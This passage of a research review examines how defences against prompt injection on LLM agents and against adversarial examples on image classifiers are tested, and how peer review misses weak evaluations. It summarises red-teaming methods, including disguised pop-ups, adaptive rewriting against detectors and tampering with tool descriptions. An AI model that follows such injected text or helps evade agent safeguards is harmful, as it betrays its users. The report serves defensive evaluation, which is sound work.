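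Most submissions failed. In the MELON challenge with one version of Gemini-2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without the defence and 0.4% with it. By that measure MELON worked very well, but at least one attack still succeeded, and an attacker could reuse the successful text against a deployed system. In other challenges, a higher share of submissions succeeded with the defence than without. With Gemini-2.5 Flash, for example, 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard and 9.3% without. The filter seems unlikely to have helped attackers. Each defence had only one task in this comparison, and different people may have attempted the two versions after different amounts of practice. The rates per submission are therefore a poor guide to how well the defences work, though the successes are real.

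### Limits of the twelve-defence study

Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these figures, because the tests differed between defences. They also chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, so a lower attack success rate may mean a stronger defence or a poorer choice of attack.

The study chose its twelve defences to cover a wide range of techniques, not as a random sample. It left out "plan-then-execute" defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any outside data. The attack was bound to fail against these defences in most of the selected test cases, because injected text cannot change a plan that already exists. The "twelve out of twelve" result therefore excludes the kind of defence most likely to have survived.

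Five of the fourteen researchers had also helped to design CaMeL, according to the author lists. That is a conflict of interest by medicine's definition, but it seems to have done little harm here, since they left CaMeL out and including it would probably have made it look good.

One of the fourteen had co-written StruQ, and another had written the page that the study cites for Prompt Sandwiching, so each belonged to a team that later broke a defence he had put forward. This is roughly what the incentive explanation predicts, because by then a successful attack would let them publish a paper instead of stopping them from publishing one. However, they also had more colleagues and better tools than before, and someone else carried out the attack on StruQ.

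The number of queries is more informative. When the search attack succeeded, it needed a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence. A default GCG run uses 256,000, so a lack of computing power can hardly explain why nobody had found these attacks. The reason might be the lack of a good method, since the search relied on Gemini-2.5 Pro to write its variants and teams that published in 2024 had no such model. Those teams could still have asked a few colleagues to try by hand, but some may not have thought of it because people had never been very effective at attacking image classifiers.

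### Static and adaptive attacks compared in 2026

Earlier in 2025, Zhan, Fang, Panchal and Kang had bypassed all eight prompt injection defences they tested, according to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). Most later comparisons also find adaptive attacks more effective than static ones, but the size of the gap varies widely.

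He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, ran several static attacks and six adaptive ones against seven defences. For each defence, they took the highest success rate among the static attacks and the highest among the adaptive ones. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, these rates averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On another small model, the gap between the two averages was 11.5 percentage points.

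These averages are not directly comparable, because the static attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on only 40, to save computation. He and colleagues call these 40 a "vulnerable subset". If those cases were easier to break than most, the choice of cases explains some of the increase. However, the adaptive attacks were probably not the strongest possible, because Nasr and colleagues report far higher rates for several of the same defences.

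He and colleagues also had their own defence, RETA, to promote. They report that the same six attacks succeeded against it 2.92% of the time on one model and 3.75% on the other. These are averages over the six attacks, whereas the 41.8% uses only the most successful attack on each defence. The comparable figure for RETA is the highest of its six rates, which they give only as below 10%, still far lower than 41.8%.

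Even the highest success rate for a single attack can be too low, because different attacks may break different cases. If each of the six attacks ran on 40 cases, 2.92% is 7 successes in 240 runs. If those successes were all on different cases, an attacker who could try all six attacks would break 7 of the 40 cases, or 17.5%.

Zhang and colleagues studied agents that browse the web using screenshots of pages. The attacker controls a pop-up on a page and succeeds if the agent downloads a file, enters login details or grants a permission. In the adaptive attack, a language model revised the pop-up as many as ten times using feedback from the defence. The table shows the defences for which the adaptive attack made the most difference in at least one setting. A browser-use agent receives the page's code as well as the screenshot, while a computer-use agent receives only the screenshot.

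| Defence | Agent | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Browser-use | 89.3% | – |
| SnapGuard | Browser-use | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction | Browser-use | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| None | Computer-use | 92.0% | – |
| SnapGuard | Computer-use | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | Computer-use | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense | Computer-use | 36.9% | 69.8% |

SnapGuard had done well against the static attack largely by accident. It measures how complex a screenshot looks, and plain borders in the test pages pushed most of those pages past its alarm threshold. Changing the look of the page was enough to evade it. The 2017 detector had similarly learned a quirk of the border pixels in pictures of digits.

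The static attack had already succeeded at least 87% of the time against most of the other defences. Several of these had stopped nearly all the pop-ups in an older benchmark, where the text stated the malicious goal openly, but the new static pop-ups looked like ordinary notices. A static attack can therefore be enough to refute a defence if it differs from the attacks the defence's designers had in mind.

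Zhang and colleagues also trained a detector on their own attack pages. It stopped every attack, but it also flagged up to 76.7% of harmless pop-ups. The detector was tested on the same kind of fixed pages it was trained on, so its perfect score is little evidence of how it would fare against an attacker who adapted to it.

### When the designers write the adaptive attack

By 2026, some defence papers included adaptive attacks written by the defence's own designers. This is better than having none, but the designers still decide how hard to attack.

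Rassul and Rashid (2026) propose *AgentShield*, a system that detects hijacked agents instead of preventing the hijacking. It gives the agent fake tools and credentials that no honest task requires, and checks details such as bank account numbers against an approved list. An attack evades AgentShield if it succeeds without setting off an alarm. They wrote 48 attacks for attackers who know a little, a lot or everything about the defence. They planned 1,728 runs, covering four models and three languages with three repeats each, and report no evasion on the two commercial models.

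That result is based on far fewer attacks than the total suggests. The two commercial models account for only about half of the runs. GPT-5-mini never carried out the attacker's instructions, so there were no successful attacks for AgentShield to detect. GPT-4o-mini carried them out 43 times, and AgentShield caught all 43. On the two open models, it missed 7 of 41 successful attacks (17%).

When Rassul and Rashid tested AgentShield on GPT-4o-mini, their ordinary attacks evaded it more often than their adaptive attacks, which they wrote specifically to evade it. AgentShield missed 12 of the 129 ordinary attacks that succeeded. This suggests that the adaptive attacks were weak, because an attacker who knew about the defence would have done better with the ordinary ones. Rassul and Rashid also wrote the adaptive prompts in advance and did not revise them when they failed.

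Rassul and Rashid acknowledge that an attack using only approved tools, values and recipients would get past every layer. Their result of zero evasions therefore means only that these 48 attacks did not evade the system on one model, not that a well-informed attacker always fails. Nothing suggests that they concealed anything. They disclose in the abstract that AgentShield missed some successful attacks, and they state the limitation above in the body of the paper, though not in the abstract.

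Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, tested their own defence more thoroughly. Most of the team work at the AI company Perplexity. RATION uses the user's request and records of similar tasks to limit what an agent may do during a task, such as whom it may email and how many actions it may take. Du and colleagues attacked it with prompts written by hand, an automated method called PAIR and a search attack modelled on that of Nasr and colleagues. The tests covered the telecoms part of DTap, a large benchmark for agents.

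| Attack | No defence | RATION | RATION after a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 42.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Written by hand | 9.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| PAIR | 64.5% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| Search | 42.2% | 15.7% | 1.2% |

The column without a defence shows whether each attack works at all. The handwritten attack succeeded only 9.0% of the time against an unprotected agent, so its 0.6% against RATION is weak evidence of robustness. PAIR and the search worked well without the defence, and both had higher success rates against RATION than the static test did. Du and colleagues published results that made their own defence look about twice as weak as the static test had. They also ran attacks optimised against RATION on rival defences without adapting the attacks, which favoured the rivals.

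The rates after the repair are harder to interpret. Du and colleagues found that most successful attacks altered the descriptions of the agent's tools, which their threat model treats as trustworthy, so these attacks do not refute their claim. They then added a safeguard that restores the descriptions, reran the attacks and measured a success rate of 1.2%. If the attacks did not search afresh with the safeguard in place, this is a static result for a new defence. Much of the original search may also have gone into altering tool descriptions, leaving the attacks that the threat model permits less explored.

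They could also have picked a harder part of the benchmark. The static attack succeeded 6.4% of the time on the telecoms tasks, compared with an average of 16.5% across DTap.

When designers report a single attack success rate, the number of attempts also matters. Narisetty and colleagues quote figures that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5, a model since superseded. An adaptive attack on it in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If all cases were equally hard and the attempts independent, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. Some cases must therefore be much harder than others, so nobody could have calculated the later figures from the first.

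### An adaptive attack that did worse than the static one

Narisetty and colleagues report an apparent exception to the pattern of broken defences. They tested Progent, which checks each action an agent proposes against rules about what the task allows. Ordinary software applies the rules, but a language model writes them and can loosen them as the task proceeds. The adaptive attack tried to persuade that model to permit a harmful action. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the table gives success rates averaged over three runs.

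| AgentDojo tasks | No defence, static attack | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Messaging (Slack) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, but an attacker who knows about Progent can still use the static attack, which succeeds 4.2% of the time, so the strongest attacker must do at least that well. The adaptive attack did better only in banking. An attacker who used it there and the static attack elsewhere would succeed about 4.8% of the time on average.

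Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the adaptive attack did worse because it had to be less forceful to look harmless to the model that writes the rules, so the agent ignored it more often. They did not run it against an agent without Progent, which would have shown whether the attack itself was weak. They say their low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They also disclose that their company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on the same approach, and that nobody has peer-reviewed the results.

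Progent's designers had already found success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2% with their own adaptive attacks, so the two sets of tests agree. In static tests by Du and colleagues, Progent lowered attack success from 62.5% to 7.1% on AgentDojo, but only from 38.7% to 31.1% on DTap, whose attacks came from an automated attacking agent instead of fixed templates. Du and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, and may have set Progent up less well than its designers would have.

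### Why limits on actions may be different

Defences that limit an agent's actions from outside the model can nevertheless be expected to hold up better, because they do not depend on how an attack is worded. A filter or a specially trained model has to recognise hostile text, and an attacker can keep rewording the text until the defence misses it. If a task permits email only to Alice, and ordinary software checks every recipient, no injected text can make the agent email somebody else, however many times the attacker tries.

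Narisetty and colleagues compare this with databases, where attackers used to insert commands into forms meant for data. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of each command before adding the user's data, rather than by getting better at recognising hostile input.

For such a defence, the claim can cover every permitted attack, not only those someone has tried. Such a claim is closer to certified robustness than to robust accuracy under attack. Readers can check the argument and the code without trusting that the designers attacked hard enough, so the conflict of interest is less likely to distort the result.

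The designers still decide what the guarantee covers. It fails if a language model writes the rules badly, and it doesn't help when the task permits the harmful action. It also doesn't cover harm done through text alone, such as a misleading summary. CaMeL's designers themselves demonstrated two indirect ways to leak information past their system. Du and colleagues measured a 28.4% attack success rate against CaMeL on DTap, compared with 0.2% on AgentDojo, though the rates alone don't show whether the attacks exploited gaps in CaMeL itself or in its setup for DTap.

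Strict limits can also prevent the agent from doing its job. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, Du and colleagues found that attacks on CaMeL succeeded 0.2% of the time, but the agent completed only 1.1% of its users' tasks while under attack. The undefended agent completed 55.1%. A defence can achieve a low attack success rate by blocking almost everything the agent does, so the rate means little unless the agent still completes its tasks.

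## How weak evaluations pass peer review and what reviewers can check

Most of the image defences that outsiders later broke had already passed peer review. Reviewers mainly receive defences that survived their authors' attacks. If robust defences are rare, most of the defences they receive are weak, even when everyone is honest and fairly careful.

### How selection concentrates weak defences

Suppose researchers develop 100 defences, of which 5 are robust and 95 are weak. (These numbers are invented.) They attack their own defences and submit only the ones that hold. If their attacks expose half of the weak defences, they submit an average of 47.5 weak ones along with the 5 robust ones. About 90% of the submitted defences are therefore weak.

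More generally, if a share π of all defences is robust and a share m of the weak ones survives every test, the share of weak defences among the survivors is

F = (1 − π)·m / ((1 − π)·m + π)

The table applies the formula with π at 5%.

| Who catches the weak defences | Weak defences left | Share of survivors that are weak |
|---|---|---|
| Authors expose half | 47.5 | 90% |
| Authors expose half, reviewers catch half of the rest | 23.75 | 83% |
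| Authors expose nine tenths | 9.5 | 66% |
| Authors expose nine tenths, reviewers catch half of the rest | 4.75 | 49% |

Reviewers who catch half of the weak defences they receive are doing quite well, but they lower the share of weak defences only from 90% to 83%. For robust defences to be in the majority, authors and reviewers together have to catch about 95% of the weak ones.

Review can even increase the share of weak defences. The table assumes that reviewers accept every defence they don't catch, but in practice they choose among papers and favour high figures. Suppose that a robust defence with an accurate but middling figure has a 20% chance of acceptance, while a weak defence with an inflated figure has a 40% chance. If authors expose half of the weak defences, reviewers then accept 19 weak ones and 1 robust one. That makes 95% of the published defences weak, compared with 90% of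 the submitted ones, so accepting papers at random would have done better. It is plausible that weak defences would report higher figures than robust ones, since adversarial training held up at 47% robust accuracy and several of the defences that failed had claimed more.

Publication records don't show how many weak defences authors and reviewers caught before publication. Seven of the nine ICLR 2018 defences (78%) failed at least partly. If every robust defence was published, that share could mean that 5% of all defences were robust and 18% of the weak ones were published, or that 20% were robust and 88% of the weak ones were published. A high failure rate among published defences therefore doesn't prove that authors attacked them half-heartedly.

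### Sabre

Some weak evaluations are easy to spot. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), a top computer security conference, accepted a paper on a defence called Sabre for its 2024 meeting. Carlini (2024) argues in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that reviewers should have rejected the paper because of its own figures.

One figure shows an accuracy of over 60% on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, when the attacker can change each pixel by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. As with the defence based on error-correcting codes, changes that large let the attacker turn every picture the same grey, so accuracy in a correct test can't exceed about 10%, the rate for guessing among ten digits.

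In another test, on spoken commands instead of digits, Sabre was 83% accurate without an attack and 94% accurate under attack. The designers explained that their defence removes noise from the input, which improves accuracy. Carlini replied that leaving the input unchanged would then be a stronger attack than any they had used. An attacker is always allowed to do that, so the robust accuracy could not have been higher than 83%.

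Carlini traced the failure to the attack code. Sabre transforms each input before classifying it, and the code used BPDA to replace the gradient of that transformation with the gradient of a substitute. When he removed the replacement by changing one line, robust accuracy fell to 0%, so the transformation evidently had a usable gradient of its own.

The designers answered that their first code release had been incomplete, and they published a new version. It rounded the input values, a step the paper had not described. According to Carlini, they said they had left out such details because these were not fundamental to the method and the conference limited paper length. He objected that if the step was unnecessary, the defence was insecure, and if it was necessary, the paper should have described it.

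Ordinary rounding has no useful gradient, so this time the attack did need BPDA, which the designers had not applied to the new step. Carlini added it, again by changing one line. His attack paper, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), reports a more modest result on digits, where this second attack succeeded 21% of the time.

The line of code that Carlini changed suggests why. It makes the rounding coarser for larger attacks. At 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, it rounds each value to the nearest 0.1. At 0.3, the usual limit for MNIST, it rounds to the nearest whole number, so every pixel becomes black or white, and a black pixel brightened by 0.3 turns black again. An ordinary digit classifier with the same rounding would get much of this protection too, so the 21% is little evidence that the rest of Sabre works.

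The designers then told Carlini that the new version needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10. He emailed them six times over six weeks asking for the code or a description, but received neither. Several exchanges with the conference's programme chairs produced nothing new either. He published his account on 6 May 2024, two weeks before the conference.

Later that month the designers supplied another version, with about 300 lines of changes that the paper again did not mention. Carlini disabled one line during the attack and broke this version too. By July his attack paper described four breaks in all.

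Nearly all of this report's information about the dispute, including the designers' replies, comes from Carlini. Readers need to trust him less about the breaks, because he published the lines of code he changed for the first two, and anyone with the rest of the code can repeat those breaks.

Nothing in his account suggests that the designers planted the bug. It looks more like a result of the uneven checking described earlier, in which a team searches for errors when an attack succeeds but not when it fails. The model became more accurate under attack, which should have prompted them to look for a mistake. The repairs are harder to interpret, because fixing a broken defence is normal engineering, but people with a published paper at stake also have a reason to keep fixing instead of conceding. Either way, after each repair the designers were defending something different from what the conference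 paper described.

### How reviewers miss impossible results

Carlini also describes a similar case from before Sabre, a paper from IEEE S&P 2023 with a graph in which attacks succeed only about 30% of the time even though they can change each pixel by 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of 1 is enough to turn any image into any other. The same paper claimed robustness against an attacker who could overwrite the central 90% of the picture, an area that fully contains almost all of the digits.

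Carlini guesses that people underestimate how hard it is to defend against adversarial examples. He writes that a reviewer who received a proof of a famous open problem in computer science would be suspicious and ask for an expert, but a claim to have stopped adversarial examples doesn't cause the same alarm. He adds that the reviewers were either unable to do the work correctly or too overworked to do it.

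Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give reasons to expect both at machine learning conferences. Reviewers are unpaid and have a few weeks, often less time than it takes to find and demonstrate a deep flaw. NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, about a tenfold increase in less than ten years, and the number of qualified reviewers has not kept up. These pressures do not fully excuse the acceptance of the two IEEE S&P papers, because a reviewer who knew what to look for could have found the impossible results without running any experiments.

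### Checks that need only the paper

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for that purpose in their 2019 guidelines. They included each item because they knew of several broken evaluations whose flaws it would have revealed. Many items require new experiments, but a reviewer can apply the following ones by reading the results. Athalye and colleagues had already listed several of these as ways to detect gradient masking.

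1. Accuracy should fall to the level of guessing when the limit on changes is large enough to erase the picture. Sabre failed this check at a limit of 0.5, and on CIFAR-10 a limit of 0.2 already makes most pictures unrecognisable. A graph of accuracy against the limit should continue until the attack succeeds on every image. If it stops earlier, it may leave out the part that would expose a faulty attack.
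2. More steps should never help the defence. An attacker who runs 1,000 steps can always keep the best result from the first 100. Accuracy should also have stopped falling by the number of steps that the authors used, and the guidelines suggest doubling that number to make sure. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, white-box attacks generally settle within 100 or 1,000 steps, though researchers have met cases that needed a million.
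3. An attack with many steps should beat an attack with one. The best-known single-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, comes from a paper that used it to show how close to linear neural networks are. Its inventors never intended it as a strong test of defences, and even a poor defence can withstand it.
4. White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks, because someone who has the model's weights can also run every black-box attack. The authors should compare the two image by image, and there should be very few images that only the black-box attack breaks. When there are many, the defence is probably masking its gradients.
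5. An adaptive attack should do at least as well as a static one, since knowing about a defence doesn't stop the attacker from using an old method. The adaptive attack on Progent failed this check.
6. The paper should state its threat model and attack settings and come with code. Schaeffer and colleagues quote Carlini's complaint that nobody could refute the claims for InstaHide, a method for protecting training data, because its inventors called it private without defining what that meant. Without the number of steps and restarts, readers can't tell how hard the authors attacked.

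The second, third, fourth and fifth checks are versions of one rule. Let S be the set of attacks available to an attacker and let R(S) be the share of inputs that none of those attacks breaks. If a better-placed attacker has a set T that contains everything in S, then

R(T) ≤ R(S)

An attacker allowed 1,000 steps can stop after 100, one with white-box access can run a black-box attack, and one who knows the defence can ignore that knowledge. A defence's accuracy should therefore never be higher against the stronger attacker. If a results table shows that it is, the authors simulated the stronger attacker badly. A reader can also correct the figure without running anything. Thermometer encoding's white-box accuracy of 80%, for example, could be at most 67%, its accuracy under the black-box attack. Sabre's 94% could likewise be at most 83%.

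The rule is exact only for a fixed model tested on the same inputs. If a defence makes random choices, its outputs vary from run to run, and a small violation may be noise. The guidelines also warn that black-box attacks tend to do badly against randomised defences, so these defences can pass the fourth check even when the gradient attack is also weak. Reviewers can instead ask whether the attack succeeds when the random choices are held fixed. If it still fails, the attack is probably faulty.

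Reviewers can also check whether the attack works on the same model without the defence, and whether the paper lists earlier defences with their re-measured accuracy. If a later attack reduced a defence's accuracy from the reported 99% to 80%, a new paper should compare its results with the 80%. A long table of attacks can make the testing look more thorough than it was. Some papers list both projected gradient descent and the basic iterative method, which are nearly identical except that projected gradient descent begins from a random starting point.

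Most of these checks carry over to language models. For instance, an attack given a hundred tries must succeed at least as often as the same attack given ten on the same test cases. The first check has no obvious equivalent, because there is usually no limit on text so loose that every defence must fail. Reviewers can only ask whether the attack beats an undefended model, which is a weaker requirement.

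### What a weak attack can still pass

Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect that some worthless defences would pass every item, and they point out that adversarial training, one of the strongest defences known at the time, did not. They also tell readers not to follow the list mindlessly.

The checks would have caught two of the broken defences described earlier, thermometer encoding and the defence based on error-correcting codes. They would have helped less with k-Winners-Take-All, where the black-box and gradient attacks were both weak, so comparing them revealed nothing. They would also have helped less with the defence that uses a detector for each class, where the flaw was in the attack's loss function. The checks look for inconsistencies between attacks, so they can miss an evaluation in which every attack is equally weak.

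A team can also satisfy each check with little effort. To make its white-box attack beat its black-box attack, it can run a weak black-box attack. To include an adaptive attack, it can borrow one designed for another defence. To respect the ceiling at 0.5, it can add a plain grey picture to its list of attacks, which would correct the graph at 0.5 but leave the attack just as weak at 0.3. A team can do all this without being dishonest. Researchers close to a deadline run what the checklist requires and move on, as we would expect if Carlini is right that they gain nothing by attacking harder.

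Rules still raise the minimum standard. A paper that would once have contained a single-step attack now contains one with more steps and some comparisons, and the crudest errors are harder to publish. But rules don't guarantee a strong attack, as Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2020 by breaking thirteen defences. When IEEE S&P accepted Sabre, the guidelines had been public for about five years. Reviewers could have rejected the paper using the first item on the list, so the problem was more that nobody had applied the rule than that the authors had gamed it.

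Authors find it harder to give a token answer when reviewers ask for an explanation. The guidelines tell authors to work out why their defence might make existing attacks fail, and then to change the attacks to account for it. A reviewer can ask for that reasoning and judge whether the attack in the paper follows from it. Reviewers can also ask authors to test the attack itself by planting adversarial examples in a model and showing that the attack finds them. Both requests take more of a reviewer's time and knowledge than a checklist does, and conferences are short of reviewers with enough of either.

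### Released code and artefact evaluation

Releasing code makes re-evaluation much quicker. According to the 2019 guidelines, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defences as attacking them. The guidelines also recommend releasing a simple script that runs the whole defence on one input, and the trained models, since some researchers can't afford to train their own. They describe the code as the definitive description of a defence, because eight pages are often too few to specify every detail.

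Some security conferences have turned this advice into rules. For its 2026 security symposium, one of the field's other leading conferences, the USENIX association required authors to make their artefacts (code, data, models and similar material) available during review or explain why they could not. If the reviewers did not accept the explanation, the authors had to share the material or have their paper rejected. After provisional acceptance, a separate committee checked that the authors had shared everything they had promised and that it matched what they had submitted. USENIX also required permanent storage, which ruled out personal websites and GitHub because authors can change or delete files there.

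Rules like these would have helped with Sabre. A permanent copy from the time of review would have shown which version of the defence the paper was about. The designers could still have improved it afterwards, but they could not easily have described a new component as part of the original.

The same committee offers to check whether the code runs and whether it reproduces the paper's results, but these checks are optional and come too late to influence acceptance. In the first of the two 2026 cycles, final papers were due by 15 January, and on 11 March the committee announced which results it had reproduced.

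An earlier or compulsory check would not solve the main problem, because anyone who reruns a weak attack gets the same high robustness figure as the authors. A badge for reproduced results confirms only R(A), the accuracy under the attack that the authors chose, and not whether a better attack exists. It could give readers false confidence if they take it as a test of the defence.

USENIX's rules for 2027 keep a compulsory open science appendix. ACM CCS, another security conference, asked for one in 2026. Authors had to list everything needed to evaluate their main contributions, give reviewers anonymous access to it and justify whatever they withheld. One accepted reason for withholding material is the danger of releasing attack methods. This exception is reasonable for attacks on deployed systems, but readers need the attack code used to test a defence in order to judge that test.

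### Narrow claims and negative results

Checks and code make weak tests harder to publish. Conferences could also encourage honest tests by accepting defences that work only against small changes, or only on one kind of data. Authors can then report the attacks that broke their defence in other cases. Narrow claims like these are also easier for outsiders to test. The 2019 guidelines accept that some defences target one threat model, and ask for tests outside it only when the authors claim general robustness.

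NeurIPS (2026) asked main-track authors to choose a contribution type for their paper, and one option was a negative result. In principle, a team that had broken its own defence could now submit that as a negative result.

NeurIPS's instructions to reviewers set a high bar for significance and originality. An experiment that did not turn out as hoped is not enough. The authors must analyse the result more deeply, and it must be surprising, meaning that it contradicts a popular belief. So many defences have been broken that one more is hardly a surprise. A proof that a whole family of defences must fail would make a good paper, but a student with one broken defence and no general lesson would probably still have nothing to publish.

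These conditions have a sensible purpose, since researchers could produce unlimited failed defences, but the effect on incentives is small. Most teams can't know in advance whether breaking their own defence will teach them something general, so they still risk losing the paper by trying.

NeurIPS also has a separate track for evaluations and datasets, with more generous reviewing instructions. NeurIPS tells that track's reviewers to reward authors for being open about the limits of their work. One of the track's categories covers replications, audits of earlier evaluations and stress tests, and the instructions describe negative results as valuable when the evidence for them is rigorous. A re-evaluation of published defences would fit this category well, but an author who wants to publish a new defence would normally submit it to the main track.

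### A conference track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to go further and set up a track for refutations and critiques. They argue that reforming review to keep bad papers out is impractical, so the field needs a better way to correct them afterwards. They say the largest machine learning conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper, no way to force authors to withdraw it, and no means of attaching a correction. Critics end up publishing on blogs and social media, where no independent expert checks their claims, while the original paper keeps the prestige of peer review. Carlini's failed appeal to the programme chairs suggests that a leading security conference had a similar problem.

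One of their examples comes from privacy research. An award-winning paper at ICML 2022, another large conference, claimed that models trained on a condensed version of a dataset protect the people in the original data. Carlini, Feldman and Nasr replied that the method gave no better privacy than a naive alternative and that a standard method outperformed it. They also found that the paper's theoretical analysis assumed something stronger than what it set out to prove. Their critique appeared as a preprint, which had less standing than the award-winning paper.

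In the proposed track, reviewers would judge whether a refutation is correct, substantive and constructive, and how influential the paper it refutes is. The conference would link each accepted refutation to the original paper. The original authors could respond and might take part in the review. Schaeffer and colleagues compare the track to the one for datasets and benchmarks at NeurIPS, which NeurIPS created because researchers had too little reason to do that work.

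One argument against a separate track is that the main tracks already accept refutations. Athalye and colleagues, for example, published their attack on the ICLR defences at ICML. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that refutations are harder to get accepted than other papers, because many reviewers don't care about the work under attack and a few have links to it. They admit that their evidence is largely anecdote and personal experience. They also have an interest in the proposal, because they wrote several of the refutations they cite and would be natural contributors to the new track.

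The proposal would mostly raise the chance that somebody publicly breaks a weak defence, because the attacker could expect a respectable publication. But if reviewers weigh the influence of the target, few people will bother to attack an obscure defence, and according to the guidelines there was only one re-evaluation for every ten defence papers posted online. Schaeffer and colleagues would also let researchers criticise their own earlier work. This would let an honest team correct itself, but it could also reward a team for holding back an attack on its own defence and publishing it separately a year later.

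By October 2026 NeurIPS had adopted something close to the proposal but narrower. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announces that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began at ICLR 2018, will be an official track at the December 2026 conference. Authors must first get their paper accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and a committee then decides whether it suits the track. The organisers say that a careful failure to reproduce a result is as valuable as a confirmation.

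Schaeffer and colleagues didn't want to call their track "Reproducibility" because reproducing a result is a different task from refuting its interpretation. The results for a weakly tested defence usually reproduce perfectly. However, the organisers of the reproducibility track also ask for papers that test the limits of a published claim or extend it to new settings, and a stronger attack on a published defence could qualify.

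Any such track has to deal with refutations that are themselves wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a 2025 paper that claimed an image defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere was not robust. Its authors later found errors in their experiments and revised their claims. Reviewers can normally verify a successful attack from its adversarial examples, but only if the attacker ran the right version of the defence and stayed within its threat model. The defence's authors are the most likely to notice such mistakes, so there is a good case for involving them in the review, although they also have the most to lose if the refutation is correct.

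## Tests of attack strength, standard attacks and automated attackers

Reviewers can ask authors to attack their own defence harder, but can seldom tell whether they have. Researchers have tried to make the published robustness figure depend less on the authors' effort by testing the attack's strength, by running the same attack on every defence and, most recently, by having AI agents write the attacks.

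### Planting adversarial examples

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) presents a test for whether an attack is too weak. The test alters the defended model so that adversarial examples certainly exist. If the defence authors' attack misses them, its failure on the original model is little evidence of robustness.

In most classifiers, many layers turn the image into a list of numbers, called features, and a simple last layer turns the features into a label. The test keeps everything except the last layer. For each test image, it works as follows:

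1. Make many copies of the image with small changes, well inside the permitted limit ε, and one or more copies with changes exactly at the limit.
2. Run the original and all the copies through the defended network up to its last layer, and record their features.
3. Train a new last layer with two labels, "inside" for the original and the copies with small changes, and "edge" for the copies at the limit. If it can't separate the two groups perfectly, skip the image.
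4. Run the authors' attack on the new classifier, starting from the original image. The attack succeeds if it finds any permitted image that the classifier labels "edge".

The attack's test score is the share of images on which it succeeds. Each copy at the limit is an adversarial example for the new classifier, because it lies within ε of the original and gets a different label. A perfect attack would therefore score 1. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95.

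The test also includes a random search, with about as many guesses as the attack makes queries. If guessing succeeds almost as often as the attack, the test was too easy to measure the attack's strength. Adding more "inside" copies makes the test harder, and more "edge" copies make it easier.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen peer-reviewed defences, and the original attacks failed it in eleven cases. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences. The other two had not yet been broken, and the test led to attacks that broke both.

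One of them, by Sarkar and colleagues, scored 0.04 on the test, so their attack missed the planted examples for 96% of the images. A bug in the code let batch normalisation, a part of the network that should have stayed fixed, keep changing during the attack. With the bug corrected and 75 attack steps instead of 20, the score rose to 1.0, and robust accuracy fell from the claimed 60.15% to 1% or less.

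The other was a detector, which needs two versions of the test because an attack must both fool the classifier and evade the detector. In the regular version, the planted examples are images that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass, since the detector may rarely react to the altered task. The inverted version therefore plants images that the detector rejects, and the attack must find one of them. The authors' attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 because it ignored the detector. A new attack that accounted for the detector scored 0.99 and lowered robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

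Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defence paper to a mathematical proof. A critic can reject a proof by finding a wrong step, without showing that the theorem is false. Likewise, a low test score would give a reviewer grounds to distrust an evaluation without working for weeks on a stronger attack. The test would also help honest authors find bugs like Sarkar and colleagues' before publication.

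### What a passing score leaves open

Two weak evaluations passed the test. In the evaluation of EMPIR, a defence that takes a majority vote among three networks, the attack tried to change the model's answer instead of moving it away from the correct label, so when the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test can't reveal this mistake because the altered classifier labels every original image correctly. In the other case, the test was too easy, since random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

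An attack can also find the planted examples and still miss the real ones, which may be harder to reach. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore call passing the test necessary for a good evaluation but not sufficient. All thirteen evaluations were weak, so the result shows how many weak evaluations the test catches, but not how likely an evaluation that passes is to be sound, which depends on how many are weak to begin with. In the earlier invented example, reviewers receive 47.5 weak defences and 5 robust ones. If they rejected 11 out of every 13 weak defences, about 7 would remain, which is still more than the 5 robust ones.

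Four of the later attacks also failed the test, even though they broke the defences they targeted. An attack that fails the test can therefore still work, but a stronger one probably exists.

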